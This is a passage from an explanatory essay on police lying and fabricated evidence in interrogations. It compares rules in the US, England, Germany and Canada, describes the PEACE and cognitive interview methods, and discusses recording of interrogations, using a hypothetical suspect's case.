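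Catlin and colleagues found no reliable increase, but this doesn't prove the effect is zero, and students who admit to sharing answers are a poor substitute for murderers. The best-known field evidence is also weak. Richard Leo, who observed American interrogations in the 1990s, found that detectives used false evidence in 30% of them and succeeded in 83% of those, compared with 78% when they confronted suspects with real evidence. The detectives chose when to lie, many interrogations involved both real and false evidence, and nobody knew which confessions were true. Still, the difference is small, and nobody has measured how much lies help with guilty suspects, if they help at all.

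Even John E. Reid and Associates, who defend lying about evidence, tell investigators that they "should never fabricate evidence," so the dispute hardly matters for Daniel's video. They now also recommend generally avoiding lies about incontrovertible or dispositive evidence, partly because of the direction courts and legislatures are taking. They warn against lying to young suspects with low social maturity, and to anyone who accepts that he may have committed the crime but can't remember it. Following the second warning would have protected Martin Tankleff once he wondered aloud whether he had blacked out.

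### England, Germany and Canada

Other democracies have tried to forbid much of this. In England, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) tells judges when to exclude a confession, but it does not explicitly forbid police to lie about evidence, although Gandhi, writing for Daily Kos, dates the English ban on deception to the act. Under section 76, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that police did not obtain the confession by oppression, or through anything said or done that was likely to make a confession unreliable. Section 78 lets a judge exclude any prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair.

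The Court of Appeal applied section 78 in *R v Mason* (1987), another arson case. Police had no real evidence against Carl Mason, so they told him and his solicitor that his fingerprint was on a piece of the bottle used to start the fire. The solicitor advised him on that basis, and Mason admitted his involvement. The judges quashed the conviction and said they hoped never to hear of such deceit again. They were especially troubled that police had deceived the solicitor. A judge who followed *Mason* would almost certainly exclude Daniel's confession. Section 76 would also let his lawyer challenge the confession's reliability, which American due process does not.

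Section 136a of Germany's Code of Criminal Procedure, in force since 1950, explicitly forbids police to impair a suspect's freedom to decide what to say through deception, ill-treatment, exhaustion, drugs or hypnosis. A court can't use a statement obtained this way even if the suspect agrees to its use. German courts read "deception" fairly narrowly. An officer may keep quiet about what he knows or leave a suspect's own mistake uncorrected, but the Federal Court of Justice has held that he may not claim overwhelming proof when he has little more than a suspicion. The spoken lie to Daniel would break that rule even without a fabricated video.

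Canadian law is closer to that of the United States. In *R v Oickle* (2000), police had questioned a volunteer firefighter about a series of fires in Nova Scotia and exaggerated the reliability of a polygraph test he had failed. The Supreme Court of Canada restored his conviction. It recognised that fabricated evidence can persuade an innocent person that denial is useless, but held that such evidence doesn't necessarily make a confession inadmissible. Judges weigh it with other signs of oppression, threats or promises. They also exclude a confession if police used a trick that would shock the community, such as posing as a prison chaplain to hear it. A Canadian judge might exclude Daniel's confession because police combined the fake video with hints of leniency, but the video alone would not necessarily be enough.

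Some evidence suggests that police can manage without lying. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, England, Germany, France and Japan are among the countries that ban or heavily restrict deception, and studies found no drop in confessions or convictions after the British reforms. But the same reforms brought recording and free legal advice to English police stations, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of ending deception. Since 1994, English juries have also been allowed to draw conclusions from a suspect's failure to mention something that he later relies on in court. American jurors may not do that when a suspect stays silent after hearing his rights, so an American detective who gave up lying would have less to replace it with.

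The closest thing to an international standard is the *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021), known as the Méndez Principles after Juan Méndez, a torture survivor and former United Nations investigator on torture. Kassin and colleagues report that researchers, police practitioners and lawyers wrote them, and that the UN Committee Against Torture and other bodies have endorsed them. Interviewers who follow them presume innocence and seek accurate information instead of a confession. The principles don't bind any government, and would affect Daniel only if his state or police department adopted them.

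### Questioning without lies

In England and Wales, officers learn a method called PEACE, which stands for preparation and planning, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. Suppose the shop's camera really did film Daniel walking past with a carrier bag at 9.40, twenty minutes before the fire. The detective might begin by listing what she knows and what could innocently explain it. She would then tell Daniel why he is there, ask him to describe his whole evening, and let him talk.

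She doesn't mention the footage yet. When he has finished, she asks open questions that would let him bring up the walk himself, such as when he last went out and what he had with him. Then she shows him the clip and asks him to explain it. If Daniel has already said that he went to buy crisps, the footage supports his account, and she can check the till records. If he has said that he never left the house, she has a real contradiction to explore. It isn't proof, because people forget short walks, especially after three beers. But she has learned something about Daniel, whereas from his reaction to a fake video she would mostly learn how convincing the video was.

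Delaying the evidence also protects the value of the suspect's answers, because he can't have learned about the time or the bag from a film he hasn't seen.

Researchers have tested several parts of this approach. Kassin and colleagues describe studies of real interrogations and laboratory interviews in which rapport with suspects produced more information and made true confessions more likely. The best-tested technique is the cognitive interview, which helps people remember by asking them, for instance, to mentally return to the scene or recall events in reverse order. In one comparison, it produced 80% more information about an event than the method taught to American federal investigators. Across 59 comparisons, it produced an average of 14 more correct details than standard interviews, with only a small increase in wrong ones.

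Most of that research involved cooperative witnesses, although some studies found benefits with suspects. The method is less useful with a suspect who says nothing. It also takes time and training, which is presumably why Washington's bill included a course. After a 2006 report on intelligence interviewing, the American government set up the High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, which brought together the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Department and funded studies of which methods work.

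The evidence favours information gathering over accusatorial methods. Kassin and colleagues cite the Campbell review, which found that accusatorial methods had 0.56 times the odds of producing a true confession and 3.83 times the odds of producing a false one, compared with information gathering. Much of that comparison is indirect, but information gathering would be a reasonable choice even if it got only as many guilty suspects to confess, because it produces fewer false confessions.

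### What a recording catches

Recording is the most widely accepted reform. In the Wilson Center for Science and Justice study, 72% of the departments required some form of it. A complete recording would show the detective telling Daniel that the footage had arrived, playing the video, cutting off his denials and offering him an excuse. It would also show how long the questioning lasted and whether Daniel or the detective first mentioned the side door. Without a recording, these facts depend on whose account is believed. Martin Tankleff and the detectives who questioned him still disagreed about such details nearly 30 years later.

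"Some form" of recording may cover much less than the full interrogation. If officers switch on the camera only for the final confession, the video shows a calm young man describing a fire, but none of the hours that led up to it. The camera angle matters too, because psychologists have found that viewers judge a confession more voluntary when they see only the suspect than when they also see the interrogator. The Wilson Center therefore recommends a neutral angle that shows both.

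Recording a whole interrogation doesn't capture what an officer says in the car or what an undercover agent says in a cell. It also doesn't reveal whether a clip shown to the suspect is fake. To check, someone has to compare the clip with what the police actually had, by obtaining the original footage or a written statement that there wasn't any. A law against forged evidence could require police to state in writing whether original footage exists whenever an officer shows a suspect a recording. Defence lawyers could then check that statement before advising a client to plead guilty, and an officer who had faked a clip would also have to lie to a court in writing.
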